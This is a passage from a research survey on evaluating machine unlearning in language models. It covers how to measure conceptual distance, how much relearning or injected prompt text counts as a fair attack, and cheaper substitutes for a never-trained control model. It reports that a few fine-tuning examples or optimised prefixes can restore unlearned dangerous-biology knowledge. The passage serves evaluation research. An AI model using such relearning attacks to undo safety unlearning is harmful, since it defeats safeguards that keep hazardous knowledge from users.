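Rinberg and colleagues used similarity and search rank to measure distance in RippleBench, but they also allow distance to be the number of links between two concepts in a knowledge graph. Links and similarity can differ: two bacteria may be similar without being mentioned together, while a disease and the scientist who discovered it are linked but not alike. Both are worth measuring because in human forgetting, similarity often made a memory vulnerable, while links to the practised items protected it.

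Distance can also come from inside the model, like the similarity of gradients that Chen and colleagues measured.

Measures of distance based on shared weights are better for explaining damage than for reporting it. If researchers define a neighbour as anything that shares weights with the target, they will almost by definition find that neighbours suffer most. A distance based on meaning is more useful for finding out which subjects the model can no longer be trusted on. Researchers should choose their definition before they see the results.

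### How much further training is fair?

With enough training, any model can learn the target from scratch, so Feng and colleagues suggest setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information a test may put into the model.

An attack that adds the same 100 tokens to every question could, in principle, supply the answers itself. Choosing among four answers takes 2 bits of information, so answering 55% of about 1,300 questions correctly takes roughly 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits.

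That is only an upper limit, and the attackers had optimised the text on fewer than ten questions. But Feng and colleagues found that text of this kind also raised the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. Researchers therefore need to give the original model the same kind of text before they treat a higher score as evidence of recovered knowledge.

Very short training is easier to interpret because a handful of examples can hardly teach a model the answers to a long test. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which training on five examples from the retain set raised an unlearned model's score on more than a thousand questions about dangerous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%.

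The right amount of training depends on the purpose. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model may care about thousands of steps, while someone asking whether the knowledge is still there will learn most from the first few. A full relearning curve, shown with the same curve for the control, lets readers choose the point that matches their concern.

### What if a never-trained control costs too much?

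Mandal and Gottwald left out the control for their largest image generator because of the cost. There are several cheaper options:

- *Use a small model.* The language models that Lee and colleagues trained from scratch had only 100 million parameters. The results may not hold for larger ones.
- *Use a ready-made pair.* Wei and colleagues released models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without the inserted texts. The version without them lacks all the inserted texts, though, so it is not an exact control for removing only some.
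- *Use facts that nobody trained on.* Biographies that Wei and colleagues randomly assigned to appear zero times can show how much the unlearned model gains on facts it never saw. This works for arbitrary details such as birthdays, but not for a subject like virology, where no untouched equivalent exists.
- *Predict the control's answers.* *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) estimates what a retrained image classifier would output from the influence of each training example. Even a perfect prediction would not show how fast the control learns, which is where Lee and colleagues found the difference.

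If none of these is possible, researchers can still give the original model the same further training and test for rebound. They can also report the return, but should not describe all of it as recovered knowledge.
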